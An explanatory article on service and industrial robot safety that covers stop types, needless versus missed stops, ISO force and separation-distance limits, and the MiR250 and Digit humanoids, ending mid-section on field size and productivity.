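# Safety versus usefulness in service robots: the cost of stopping too often

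## What makes a robot stop, and when is a stop needless?

Service robots do useful work for people outside factory production, such as carrying linen through hospitals, cleaning shop floors and bringing parcels to front doors. A factory arm usually works behind a fence, but a service robot moves among untrained people who may be very young, frail or distracted. Its makers therefore build it to stop when its sensors detect somebody too close, or when its software finds no path that it rates as safe. Stopping prevents injuries, but it also reduces working time, blocks people's way and can itself cause harm, and many stops protect nobody. Designers have to trade off these needless stops against the opposite error, in which the robot drives on when somebody is in danger.

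A delivery robot in the corridor of a block of flats might stop a few metres short of an approaching resident and drive on once the resident has passed. If the corridor was wide enough for both of them, the stop was needless because it protected nobody. *Look Further* (2026), a pilot study of a robot meant for residential buildings, tested this manoeuvre on ten people, with a hidden operator controlling the robot. It also tested two others, in which the robot either kept to one side at constant speed or began in the middle and moved aside. The stop generally got the lowest rating, though a pilot with ten people is weak evidence of what residents want.

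### From the scanner to the brakes

The user guide for the MiR250, MiR (2020), describes the whole sequence of events inside the robot during such a stop. The MiR250, made by the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots, is a low wheeled platform that carries up to 250 kg around industrial sites. It is related to service robots but is not strictly one.

Safety laser scanners on the robot measure the distance to whatever reflects their light. The robot stops when they detect a person or object inside the protective field, a zone around the robot. The field reaches farther ahead at higher speeds, which sensors on the wheel motors measure, because a faster robot needs more room to stop. It reaches 80 mm ahead when the robot turns on the spot, 780 mm between 0.5 and 0.9 m/s (a slow walk), and 2.85 m at top speed. At the sides, it stays at 210 mm at every speed.

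The scanners send signals to a safety controller, a small industrial computer separate from the one that plans routes. If something enters the active field, the safety controller opens switches, cutting the current to the motors and brakes. MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists spring-applied brakes, which current holds open and springs clamp shut when the current is cut. A dead battery or a severed cable therefore also stops the robot.

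Once the field has been empty for two seconds, the robot drives on by itself. A fully loaded MiR250 then needs at least 9.5 m to reach its top speed of 2 m/s, according to its specification sheet (MiR, 2024).

Many of these stops have nothing to do with people. The same controller halts the robot if it goes too fast, if one wheel slips so that the two wheel speeds no longer match, or if two duplicate safety circuits disagree. After such a fault, the robot stays where it is until someone deals with the cause and presses a restart button. A fault at night in an empty building can therefore stop the robot for the rest of the shift, while a passer-by delays it by only seconds.

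### Protective stops, emergency stops and stop categories

Every stop described so far is a protective stop, which the robot's safety system triggers by itself. In an emergency stop, a person presses a button, usually a red one, and the robot needs a deliberate reset afterwards. MiR's *Types of stop* says that someone has to release the button and then press a flashing restart button. The same page describes a normal stop, in which a user or a scheduled task pauses the robot and all moving parts keep their power supply. MiR's technical manual adds that the safety controller does not monitor these pauses. Route-planning software can also hold a robot still long before anyone reaches its protective field, which is how robots freeze in crowds.

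The emergency stop has the wider purpose of the two. Under the standard definition, which the Finnish research institute VTT reproduces, it is meant to avert or reduce both hazards to people and damage to machinery. It is a poor main defence because it works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button in time. *Robot stopping functions*, a safety manual from the robot maker ABB, calls it a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards. MiR also warns that its emergency buttons are not made for frequent use and that a worn one may fail when somebody needs it, which makes it risky for staff to press the button whenever a robot is in their way.

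A separate classification describes how the machine comes to rest. It comes from IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and has three categories, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* defines for robot arms:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the robot brakes under control along its path, then removes it at standstill.
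- **Category 2** is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards.

According to *Stop category*, documentation from another arm maker, Rainbow Robotics, a robot can resume after a category 2 stop as soon as the danger has gone, but it needs a restart after a category 0 or 1 stop. Because the motors stay powered in a category 2 stop, they could still move. Rainbow's controller therefore monitors the arm's position and triggers a category 0 stop if the arm shifts.

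Robot makers do not agree on which stop categories to use for emergency and protective stops. MiR's emergency stop is category 0. Universal Robots' arms use category 1 for the emergency stop and category 2 for the stop that a light curtain or scanner triggers. ABB generally prefers controlled stops because they reduce wear on the robot and let production resume sooner. The choice also depends on the robot's build. Cutting power suits a wheeled platform but would make a robot that balances on two legs fall over.

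### Needless and missed stops

A stop is needless if nobody would have been hurt had the robot kept moving. A missed stop is a failure to stop when someone was in danger. A robot's log cannot show whether a stop was needless, because that depends on what would have happened without it. The log records that the detection field was occupied at 14:02, but someone has to judge whether the person would have stepped aside.

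Needless stops happen in two ways. The first is sensor error. MiR warns that bright sunlight and reflective or transparent objects can make its robot detect things that do not exist. The second is when the sensor correctly detects a person in the protective field who was about to leave it. The field registers presence, which is only a rough indicator of danger, so improving the laser will not remove these stops. According to MiR's guide, in areas where people and pallets are always on the move, the robot will stop and reassess its path many times a day, "thereby wasting valuable time". MiR advises marking such areas on the map so that the robot avoids them.

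For a given sensor, nearly every adjustment that removes needless stops also lets some dangers through. According to MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, the robot stops for obstacles wider than about 70 mm, roughly the width of a lower leg. With a threshold of 30 mm, it could stop for a broom handle leaning in the corridor. With a threshold of 150 mm, it would ignore the broom but also a child's leg. Shortening the detection field involves a similar tradeoff, because the robot stops for fewer passers-by but has less room to brake if one stumbles in front of it.

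The MiR250 lets its owner trade some safety for fewer stops. In tight spots, the robot can shrink, or "mute", its protective fields. It then drives at no more than 0.3 m/s with flashing lights and a warning sound. The robot needs a corridor 1.45 m wide in its default set-up, but only 0.90 m when muted and with a footprint of 820 by 600 mm. MiR cautions that a muted robot may not stop in time to avoid a person, and tells owners to mark the area and keep people out. Another setting, meant to prevent stops in front of sunny windows, makes the robot ignore whatever its 3D cameras detect. It must then detect obstacles with only its laser scanners, which scan at about shin height.

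A better sensor, or a second one of a different kind, can reduce both missed and needless stops, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed. Sometimes changing the building is enough. For example, the scanners can't detect some glass, so MiR suggests putting window film on it at scanner height. This prevents collisions without making the robot stop more often for passers-by.

### Why most alarms are false

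Even a very good detector produces mostly needless stops if danger is rare. Call every occasion on which a person comes near the robot an encounter, and suppose that 1 encounter in 10,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that the detector catches 99.9% of the dangerous encounters and fires in only 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented for the sake of the sum. A million encounters then turn out as follows:

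| | Robot stops | Robot carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in danger (100 encounters) | 99.9 needed stops | 0.1 missed stops |
| Nobody in danger (999,900 encounters) | 9,999 needless stops | 989,901 uneventful passes |

The robot makes about 100 needless stops for each needed one. Someone who watches it for a month may never see a stop that protected anyone, and could reasonably conclude that the safety system is broken, even though it misses only one danger in a thousand.

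The ratio of needless to needed stops depends mainly on the false alarm rate and how rare danger is. It hardly depends on how well the detector catches danger. Raising the catch rate from 99.9% to 100% leaves the ratio at about 100 to 1. If only 1 encounter in 100,000 is dangerous, the same detector makes about 1,000 needless stops for each needed one, so a larger share of its stops will be needless at safer sites. For needless stops to equal needed ones in the original case, the detector could fire in only about 1 in 10,000 harmless encounters, a hundredth of the assumed rate.

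If the owner lowers the sensitivity so that false alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% and the catch rate falls from 99.9% to 99%, needless stops drop from 9,999 to about 1,000 per million encounters, while missed stops rise from 0.1 to 1. The owner avoids about 10,000 needless stops for each additional missed one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who gets to decide and on what a missed stop does to a person, which varies with the robot's speed, weight and sharp edges.

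The calculation's false alarm rate of 1% is too low for machines like the MiR250 if an encounter means stepping into the protective field. A plain protective field stops the robot for practically everyone who enters it, so the rate would be close to 100%. A 1% rate requires either a broader definition of an encounter or software that can tell a passer-by from a person in the way.

Makers' reliability figures don't supply the missing numbers either. MiR rates its personnel detection at 7.36 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 155 years of continuous running. This rate covers only equipment breakdowns that disable the protection. If a working scanner's beam passes through a glass door and the robot hits the door, that doesn't count as a failure.

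### Which standards cover which machines

The rules for stopping depend on the type of machine and who may come near it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standards.

ISO 13482 is the closest existing standard for service robots. The current edition, from 2014, covers only personal care robots, including machines that carry or physically assist a person. Its replacement is meant to cover service robots in personal and professional use, but in June 2026 ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase. An earlier draft of the replacement, ISO (2024), adds rules for robots that use lifts and excludes medical devices, toys and any robot faster than 20 km/h.

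ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, chiefly arms, and both of its parts date from 2025. The second part, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for arms that share a workspace with people. This includes separation monitoring, which slows or stops a robot according to its distance from people, and force limiting, which permits contact below set limits. ANSI still sells the 2016 specification with the 2025 parts in its *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* package. ISO 10218-2 excludes service robots and places open to the public. According to CSA Group's *ISO/TS 15066:2016* page, the 2016 specification also applies only to industrial robots, though its principles can be useful elsewhere. Service robot designers who borrow its contact limits are therefore using numbers meant for working adults.

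ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, including the MiR250. Its second edition, ISO (2023), is current, and DIN's *Industrial trucks* project page shows that a revision has been under way since December 2023. The standard does not cover the additional hazards of trucks in public zones, which are open to people without training or instruction, and refers readers to ISO 13482 for those. ISO 13482 therefore becomes relevant when a transport robot moves from a warehouse to a hospital lobby, even if the robot is unchanged.

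### Driverless cars as a comparison

None of these standards was written for driverless cars, and the ISO 13482 draft expressly sets no requirements for robots in road traffic. The cars belong in the comparison because they raise the same question of when to stop. Like service robots, they work among untrained people, rely on sensors that can miss real hazards or report false ones, and usually respond to trouble by stopping. Their safe state, the condition a machine is meant to enter when something goes wrong, is called the minimal risk condition and is usually a stop at a place chosen to limit the danger. Outsiders can also observe their errors, which happen on public streets.

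Cars differ from hospital robots first in speed and mass. At 50 km/h a car moves about seven times as fast as a MiR250 at full speed, so it has some 48 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram, and it is also far heavier. A missed stop that would bruise a shin in a corridor can kill someone on a road. A needless stop is also more dangerous on a road, because other drivers may not be able to brake in time to avoid a car that halts in a traffic lane. Cars are also subject to traffic law, which determines who must give way at a junction and where a vehicle may stand, while a robot and a nurse who meet at a ward door can rely only on courtesy. Findings about false alarms and stranded cars can inform the design of a hospital robot, but the cars' injury rates cannot be applied to it.

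## How do moving parts injure people, and is stopping always the safe response?

At the speed of a hospital robot, the harm from a collision depends heavily on whether the person can move away. If a delivery cart bumps a nurse's shin in an open corridor, it pushes the leg back and the nurse steps aside. If there is a bed frame behind the leg, the cart squeezes the leg against it for as long as the wheels push or the brakes hold. Stopping the cart ends the danger in the corridor, but may leave the leg trapped against the bed.

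### Impacts, trapping and falls

In an impact, a moving part hits someone who is free to recoil. The contact lasts a fraction of a second, and the harm depends on the part's speed, mass and shape. The most common injuries from industrial robots, however, are clamping and squeezing, according to *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*.

Clamping happens at pinch points, which are gaps between parts, or between a part and a surface, that can close on a body part. An arm has one wherever two links fold together, and a gripper is a pinch point by design. In July 2022, a chess-playing arm at a tournament in Moscow seized the finger of a seven-year-old opponent and broke it. Crushing involves a bigger gap, such as the one between a robot and a wall. In November 2023, a robot that stacked boxes of peppers in South Korea pushed a man who was inspecting it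 against a conveyor belt, and he died.

Entanglement happens when a turning wheel or joint catches something loose, such as hair, a sleeve or a lanyard, and winds it in, pulling the person towards the machine. The robot may never strike the body, so a collision sensor can miss the entanglement.

A mobile robot can also run over a foot, or the hand of a child sitting on the floor. In these accidents, the robot's weight matters more than its speed, and stopping at the wrong moment leaves that weight on the person, as when a driverless car stayed on a teenager's foot.

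Finally, a tall robot can fall on someone. The two-legged Digit 5, from the American company Agility Robotics, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. If a stiff post of that height tips over, its top hits the floor at about 7 m/s, more than three times the top speed of a MiR250. A robot with knees would not fall exactly like a post, but even one that walks slowly can hit someone hard when it falls.

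### How much force is too much?

A robot that hands over a cup or steadies a patient has to touch people. Force limiting allows this as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits for each region of the body. The usual limits come from the ISO/TS 15066 specification, and ISO 10218-2:2025 includes them unchanged (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*).

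The specification sets separate limits for a brief impact and a sustained clamp. A contact of less than half a second counts as brief ("transient" in the standards), and its limit is at least twice the sustained one. For the chest, the sustained limit is 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and the brief limit is 280 N.

These limits are based on pain rather than injury. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. The limits also draw on earlier recommendations from German accident insurers. The insurers' umbrella body, DGUV (2019), describes most of the original values as provisional, because the committee had no complete set of verified limits when it published the specification.

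The Mainz team pressed slowly, so its data don't directly measure the effects of impacts. The committee used the factor of two to convert the data into values for impacts. That factor has held up reasonably well. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also puts the pain threshold for impacts at about twice the threshold for pinching, although its own trial covered only two places on the body. A larger experiment, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, tested both impacts and pinching on 112 people. Designers can use its results to calculate a limit for any chosen share of the working-age population.

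A robot that stays within the specification's limits can still cause pain. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, people began to feel pain below those limits and reached the most they could bear above them. Even at that point, very few people bruised, and those bruises were minor. The experimenters used the third quartile of their measurements as the representative value, which is common in this field, but three quarters of the subjects already feel pain at a limit chosen that way.

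Zanella and colleagues nevertheless consider pain a cautious criterion, because it sets in before even mild injury. That argument is convincing for the healthy adults in the experiments, but weaker for toddlers and for old people with thin skin and brittle bones, whom a service robot is likely to meet. Their margin between pain and injury may be much smaller.

### From a force to a speed

A designer cannot easily control the force of an accidental collision, but can limit the robot's speed beforehand. The specification relates force to speed with a simple model that treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k.

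On contact, the spring compresses and slows the robot while it pushes the body part away. The force peaks when both move at the same speed. Total momentum stays constant, so that shared speed is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H). By then the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is ½μv², where

μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R).

That energy is now in the spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two amounts equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within its limit:

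v = F / √(μk).

What happens after the peak makes no difference. As Zanella and colleagues stress, the flesh has already taken its greatest load by then, whether the robot and the person bounce apart or move on together.

Take a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg that hits someone's chest. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's table, which gives the chest a mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a sustained limit of 140 N. The limit for a brief impact is therefore 280 N. The combined mass μ is 1 / (1/40 + 1/10) = 8 kg, and the stiffness in standard units is 25,000 N/m. The robot may move at

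v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s,

or about half an adult's walking speed. At the peak, the chest has given way by 11 mm.

The same calculation gives quite different speeds for other parts of the body. The last column of this table is for a trapped body part, which cannot recoil, so its mass is treated as infinite and the force has to stay within the sustained limit.

| Body region | Sustained limit | Brief limit | Top speed, free to recoil | Top speed, trapped |
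|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 0.78 m/s | 0.35 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 0.36 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Hand or finger | 140 N | 280 N | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

A free hand is light and moves away when hit, so the robot may move fast. If something holds the hand in place, the permitted speed drops to about an eighth of the free-hand speed. The lower leg has a low speed limit even when nothing is behind it, because a standing person's weight keeps the leg from recoiling. The specification therefore treats the lower leg as having the mass of the whole body, 75 kg.

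This formula restricts heavy mobile robots to low speeds. A platform that weighs 250 kg with its load could touch a shin at no more than 0.14 m/s, less than half the speed of a MiR250 with muted protective fields. It would then take almost six minutes to travel 50 m. Force limiting suits light arms, but a heavy platform has to stop before it touches anyone or carry enough padding to raise the allowed contact speed.

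The robot's mass is an estimate. The specification takes half the mass of the moving parts and adds the load, so the 10 kg robot could be an arm with 16 kg of moving parts holding a 2 kg object. The mass a person feels depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues note that the rule overestimates this mass in some poses, which slows the robot for no benefit, and underestimates it in others, which permits dangerous speeds.

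### The formula on a test bench

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, checked the formula against measured forces. They drove four commercial robot arms into a device that imitates the stiffness of a body part and records the force. They focused mainly on cases where a hand is trapped only briefly because the arm quickly backs away.

The specification is ambiguous about a short contact with a trapped hand. In one place it defines a transient contact by whether the person can recoil, and in another it adds that the contact must be short. This contact meets only the second condition. With the same 280 N force limit, an engineer who treats the hand as free gets a speed limit of about 1.25 m/s for the UR10e, a Universal Robots arm, while one who treats it as trapped gets 0.28 m/s.

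Kirschner and colleagues did not test the higher speed because they expected a force above 500 N, more than the device could take. Even at the lower speed of 0.28 m/s, Techman's TM5 700 arm exceeded the limit at two positions, producing 427 N at one and 292 N at the other.

For the back, however, the formula often overestimated the force. A Franka Emika arm moving at 0.40 m/s, the speed the trapped-body calculation allows, produced at most 191 N, although the limit was 420 N. An engineer who relies on the formula can therefore make a robot too fast around hands and slower than necessary around backs.

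Measuring the forces avoids both errors, but takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part. Three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and someone has to repeat the work whenever the robot's task changes. That is tolerable for a factory arm that does the same job for a year, but a household robot that picks up a different object every few minutes would need another way to find its safe speeds.

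### Removing the hazard instead of stopping

Zanella and colleagues note that a robot could trivially meet the safety requirements by staying switched off. Good mechanical design is better because it removes a hazard while the robot keeps working. A pinch point too narrow for a finger needs no sensor, so it causes no needless or missed stops.

Designers can make a gap safe by keeping it too narrow for a fingertip throughout the movement, or wide enough that the body part still fits when the gap is at its smallest. For the second option, ISO 13854 sets minimum gaps of 25 mm for a finger, 100 mm for a hand and 500 mm for the whole body. Where neither option works, a cover or flexible sleeve over the joint keeps fingers out. Covers over wheels and shafts also keep out hair and clothing.

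Padding changes the collision by acting as a second spring in line with the flesh. If the robot hits a hand, which has a stiffness of 75 N/mm in the specification, through a pad with a stiffness of 25 N/mm, the combined stiffness is about 19 N/mm and the permitted speed doubles. The pad must be thick enough to compress by 11 mm at 280 N, because it no longer helps once it is flat. The collision tests in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* support this reasoning. With a soft skin on the arm, a version of the formula that included the skin's stiffness predicted safe speeds better overall than the original.

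Rounded edges help because they spread the force. Where pressure sets the limit, doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permitted speed, according to Zanella and colleagues. A rounded arm loses this benefit when it holds a sharp object such as scissors.

A lighter arm can also move faster. Reducing its effective mass from 10 to 5 kg raises the speed limit for contact with the chest from 0.63 to 0.84 m/s. The improvement is modest, and a light arm usually lifts less.

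Joints can also yield when someone pushes them. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe an arm for service robots with a spring and a damper in its joints, which absorb part of the impact. Their own method imitates this with software that drives the motors so that the arm responds as though it were lighter. In simulations, this let the arm move faster within the same force limits. Unlike the software, a physical spring still works if the computer crashes.

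None of this helps much against the weight of a large robot, since no practical amount of foam would make it safe to lie under a 129 kg machine.

### When a stop comes too late, or holds on

Early force-limited arms detected contact by monitoring motor current for unexpected changes, and then stopped. This response is too slow to reduce the first spike of force much, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). In the chest example, the force peaks about 28 milliseconds after first touch, and the robot would have to detect the contact, rule out a false alarm and brake within that time. Only a speed limit that applies before the collision protects the person from the blow.

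Stopping after contact still keeps the motors from pushing further, but it can also turn a permitted impact into clamping that exceeds the limit. Suppose an arm presses a hand against a table, detects the contact and brakes when the force has reached 250 N, which is within the 280 N limit for a brief impact. If the brakes then hold the joint in place, the flesh stays compressed. After half a second the sustained limit of 140 N applies, and the arm exceeds it without moving, even though the log would show a successful protective stop.

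A person trapped by a robot arm needs it to let go. Many collaborative arms therefore back away after a collision, and Kirschner and colleagues cite Universal Robots' UR5e and the Franka Emika arm as examples. Backing away requires motor power, which a category 0 stop cuts immediately. So a bystander who sees a trapped finger and hits the emergency button may lock the finger in place. Someone then has to release the brakes by hand or push the joint back against the brakes.

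Automatic release can also injure people. If the brakes on a raised arm open without motor power, the arm can drop onto the person underneath, and an arm that backs away may hit somebody behind it. The right response depends on what the robot is touching and on which side, and a simple protective stop doesn't account for either. Designers can avoid some of these problems by giving joints so little force, or so much slack, that a person can push them open without help.

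### Digit: from a remote button to sitting down

A robot that has to balance falls when it loses power, because it stays upright only by continually measuring and correcting its posture. China's first national standards for humanoid robots require them to update those measurements at least 200 times a second, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京日报.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company learned this with Digit, a robot that moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories. The third generation's only safety-rated protection was a remote emergency stop.

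The company then added a safety controller, but mounted it outside the robot. When communication between the two failed, Digit fell over. Presumably the robot cut its power when it lost the signal, just as a MiR250 stops when a cable is severed. That rule protects people near a wheeled robot, but it means a radio fault could make a two-legged robot fall beside someone who had been in no danger.

In March 2025, Agility Robotics presented a category 1 stop and a built-in safety controller for its robot Digit, along with emergency buttons on the robot's body and on a wireless hand-held control. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* (heise online) explains that the category 1 stop lets Digit come to rest without falling over. Digit now also makes a controlled stop if it loses communication. This solves the problem of the lost signal, but the stop still depends on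 working motors and a charged battery, and no stop category will keep the robot upright if either fails in mid-step.

The company did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit it had deployed worked behind barriers. Barriers are very effective, but they take up a lot of space. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, argued that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own "10-by-20" plexiglass enclosure. If he meant feet, the 150 enclosures would cover about 2,800 m² in total. They would also keep the robots away from most of the work that people do.

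On 15 September 2026, Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a model meant to work without them, in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). Digit 5 monitors its surroundings for people and responds, in the company's words, by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, told the news site Ars Technica that the robot's response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected".

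Sitting down makes mechanical sense because a lower body has less far to fall and a seated robot can lose power without toppling. But the robot has to sit down while its motors still work, so it must detect a person early. A false alarm is also more disruptive for a legged robot than for a wheeled one. A MiR250 drives on once the person has gone, while Digit 5 has to stand up again and may first have to deal with the load in its hands.

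The company says Digit 5 offers "cooperative safety", which means sharing a space with people at a safe distance. The term does not imply that contact is harmless. The Chinese standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 m/s for humanoids near people, about half the pace of a stroll. If a 129 kg robot hit someone's chest at that speed, the formula for robot arms would give a force of about 390 N, well above the 280 N limit, even counting only half the robot's mass. A robot this heavy therefore has to avoid contact altogether at any useful speed.

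Digit 5 will also rely on equipment outside its body. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that FORT Robotics will contribute a hand-held stop control and systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. A wall-mounted sensor can detect things around a corner that the robot's own sensors would miss. But it also brings back the dependence on a communication link that made the earlier Digit fall, so the onboard controller has to keep the robot safe when the link drops.

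We don't yet know how well all this works. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, and the public claims about its safety come mostly from its maker. Claims Journal puts the company's experience at more than 65,000 operating hours, but earlier models worked behind barriers. So although those hours are good evidence of how reliably Digit moves bins, they are very little evidence of how often it would sit down for no reason or fail to notice a worker. The same article calls legged humanoids less predictable than similar robots on wheels, and a bigger safety risk near people.

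### ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for balancing robots

No finished international standard yet deals specifically with industrial robots that fall over without power, though ISO 25785-1 is meant to. Agility Robotics proposed it, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, and the company's engineers are helping to write it. They bring rare practical experience to the committee, but their company also has a product to sell. This is common on standards committees and is one reason they need members from other companies and from outside the industry.

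The draft standard was a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, at the start of consultation among committee members. A wider public enquiry and a final vote normally follow, so the requirements can still change. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard. The lag is typical of the field. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that attention to key safety standards trails behind the technology.

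The draft applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have any number of legs, or balance on two wheels. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and a planned second part will cover how to install such robots safely in a workplace.

The draft of ISO 25785-1 covers only industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots, medical robots and commercial floor cleaners, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for robots outside industry. The standard might therefore cover a legged robot in a staff-only hospital basement, but not in the lobby, where it could fall on a visitor.

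## How far from a person must a robot stop, and how much work is lost?

A robot that is too heavy or too fast for force limiting has to rely on separation monitoring. Its protective field must be long enough for the robot to stop before a person reaches it. A long field lets the robot move fast, but people often walk into the field and stop the robot. Shortening the field reduces these stops, but the robot then has to move slowly enough to stop within the shorter distance. Frequent stops and slow movement both reduce working time, and which reduces it more depends on where people walk.

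### The stopping distance, term by term

Suppose a robot moving at speed v and a person walking at speed v_h approach each other, and the person enters the robot's protective field. The robot continues at speed v for a reaction time t_r, while the scanner detects the person, the safety controller processes the signal and the brakes engage. In that time it travels v·t_r.

The robot then brakes at a constant deceleration a and comes to rest after v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2a). The person keeps walking for the whole t_r + v/a seconds and covers v_h(t_r + v/a). The last term, C, is a margin for the scanner's measuring error and for how far an arm or hand can reach into the field before the scanner detects it.

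Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, add these up to get the smallest permissible field radius R:

R ≥ v·t_r + v_h(t_r + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C.

The ISO/TS 15066 specification has a slightly longer version of the formula, which includes separate allowances for uncertainty about the person's position and the robot's (*Safe physical HRI*, 2019). According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the formula into a normative annex, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

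The table below uses a reaction time of 0.2 s, braking at 2 m/s², a margin of 0.2 m and a person walking at 1.6 m/s. All except the walking speed are round numbers chosen for the example.

| Robot speed | Robot travels while reacting | Robot travels while braking | Person walks | Margin | Field needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.25 m | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 1.77 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.16 m | 0.96 m | 0.20 m | 1.48 m |
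| 0.5 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.06 m | 0.72 m | 0.20 m | 1.08 m |

In every row, roughly two thirds of the field allows for the person's walking. If people stood still, a robot moving at 1.0 m/s would need only 0.65 m, rather than 1.77 m. The robot's stopping time therefore matters more than the distance it covers while stopping. At 1.0 m/s, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm to the field, because the robot and the person are both moving. Braking twice as hard would shorten the field to 1.25 m.

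Robot arms vary a lot in how fast they stop. The arm in *Safe physical HRI* took 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to come to rest. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.85 m in that time, and the arm's own movement adds to the distance needed. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example with a reaction time of 4 ms and a stopping time of 100 ms, for a total distance of only 0.236 m before any allowance for the sensor. That looks too small, because the example assumes the arm stops from 5 m/s within 50 mm, while an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 100 ms travels 250 mm. The total would then be about 0.44 m, which is still short enough for a person to work beside the arm.

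The formula also works in reverse. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves it for the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person who is a distance S away:

v = √(v_h² + (a·t_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a·t_r − v_h.

With the values from the table, a robot 1.0 m from a person may approach at up to 0.43 m/s. It must stand still at 0.52 m or less, because the person covers 0.32 m during the reaction time and the margin adds the other 0.20 m.

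### Why the person walks at 1.6 m/s

A simple scanner detects that something is in its field, but the safety system doesn't calculate how fast it is approaching, so the designer has to assume a speed. The usual figure comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place light curtains, scanners and other safeguards around machinery. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the standard's two values as 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for arm and hand movements.

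A speed of 1.6 m/s is 5.8 km/h, a brisk walk. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, describes its speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". The standard grew out of a European standard from 1998, according to *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview with a standards expert at the scanner manufacturer SICK.

That experience comes from machinery, though, and the standard applies only to people aged 14 and over and doesn't cover running, jumping or falling. Those limits are reasonable in a factory, but in a shopping centre or a children's ward they exclude some of the people most likely to get in the robot's way.

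At 1.0 m/s, the robot in this example has a 1.77 m field. If a child runs at it at 3 m/s, it needs 2.75 m, almost a metre more, so it may not stop in time. If an elderly patient shuffles towards it at 0.8 m/s, it needs only 1.21 m, so it stops more than half a metre earlier than it has to, and may stop when it didn't need to at all. Assuming 3 m/s for everyone would protect the child, but the robot would also stop for many more people who are merely walking past.

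The formula also causes needless stops because it assumes that a person walks straight at the robot and never looks up, whereas most people who enter the edge of the field are only passing by. Objects that aren't people also enter the field. In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) add a term to the formula for the type of object approaching, so that the robot need not keep the distance meant for a human when a machine passes.

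### Why the biggest field isn't always the most productive

The largest field that fits permits the highest speed, but the robot must stop, wait and restart after every intrusion. Suppose this takes 12 seconds each time, and the three fields in the table have 120, 40 and 10 intrusions an hour. These intrusion rates are invented, but they could occur where a busy walkway crosses the outer part of the largest field and mostly misses the smaller ones.

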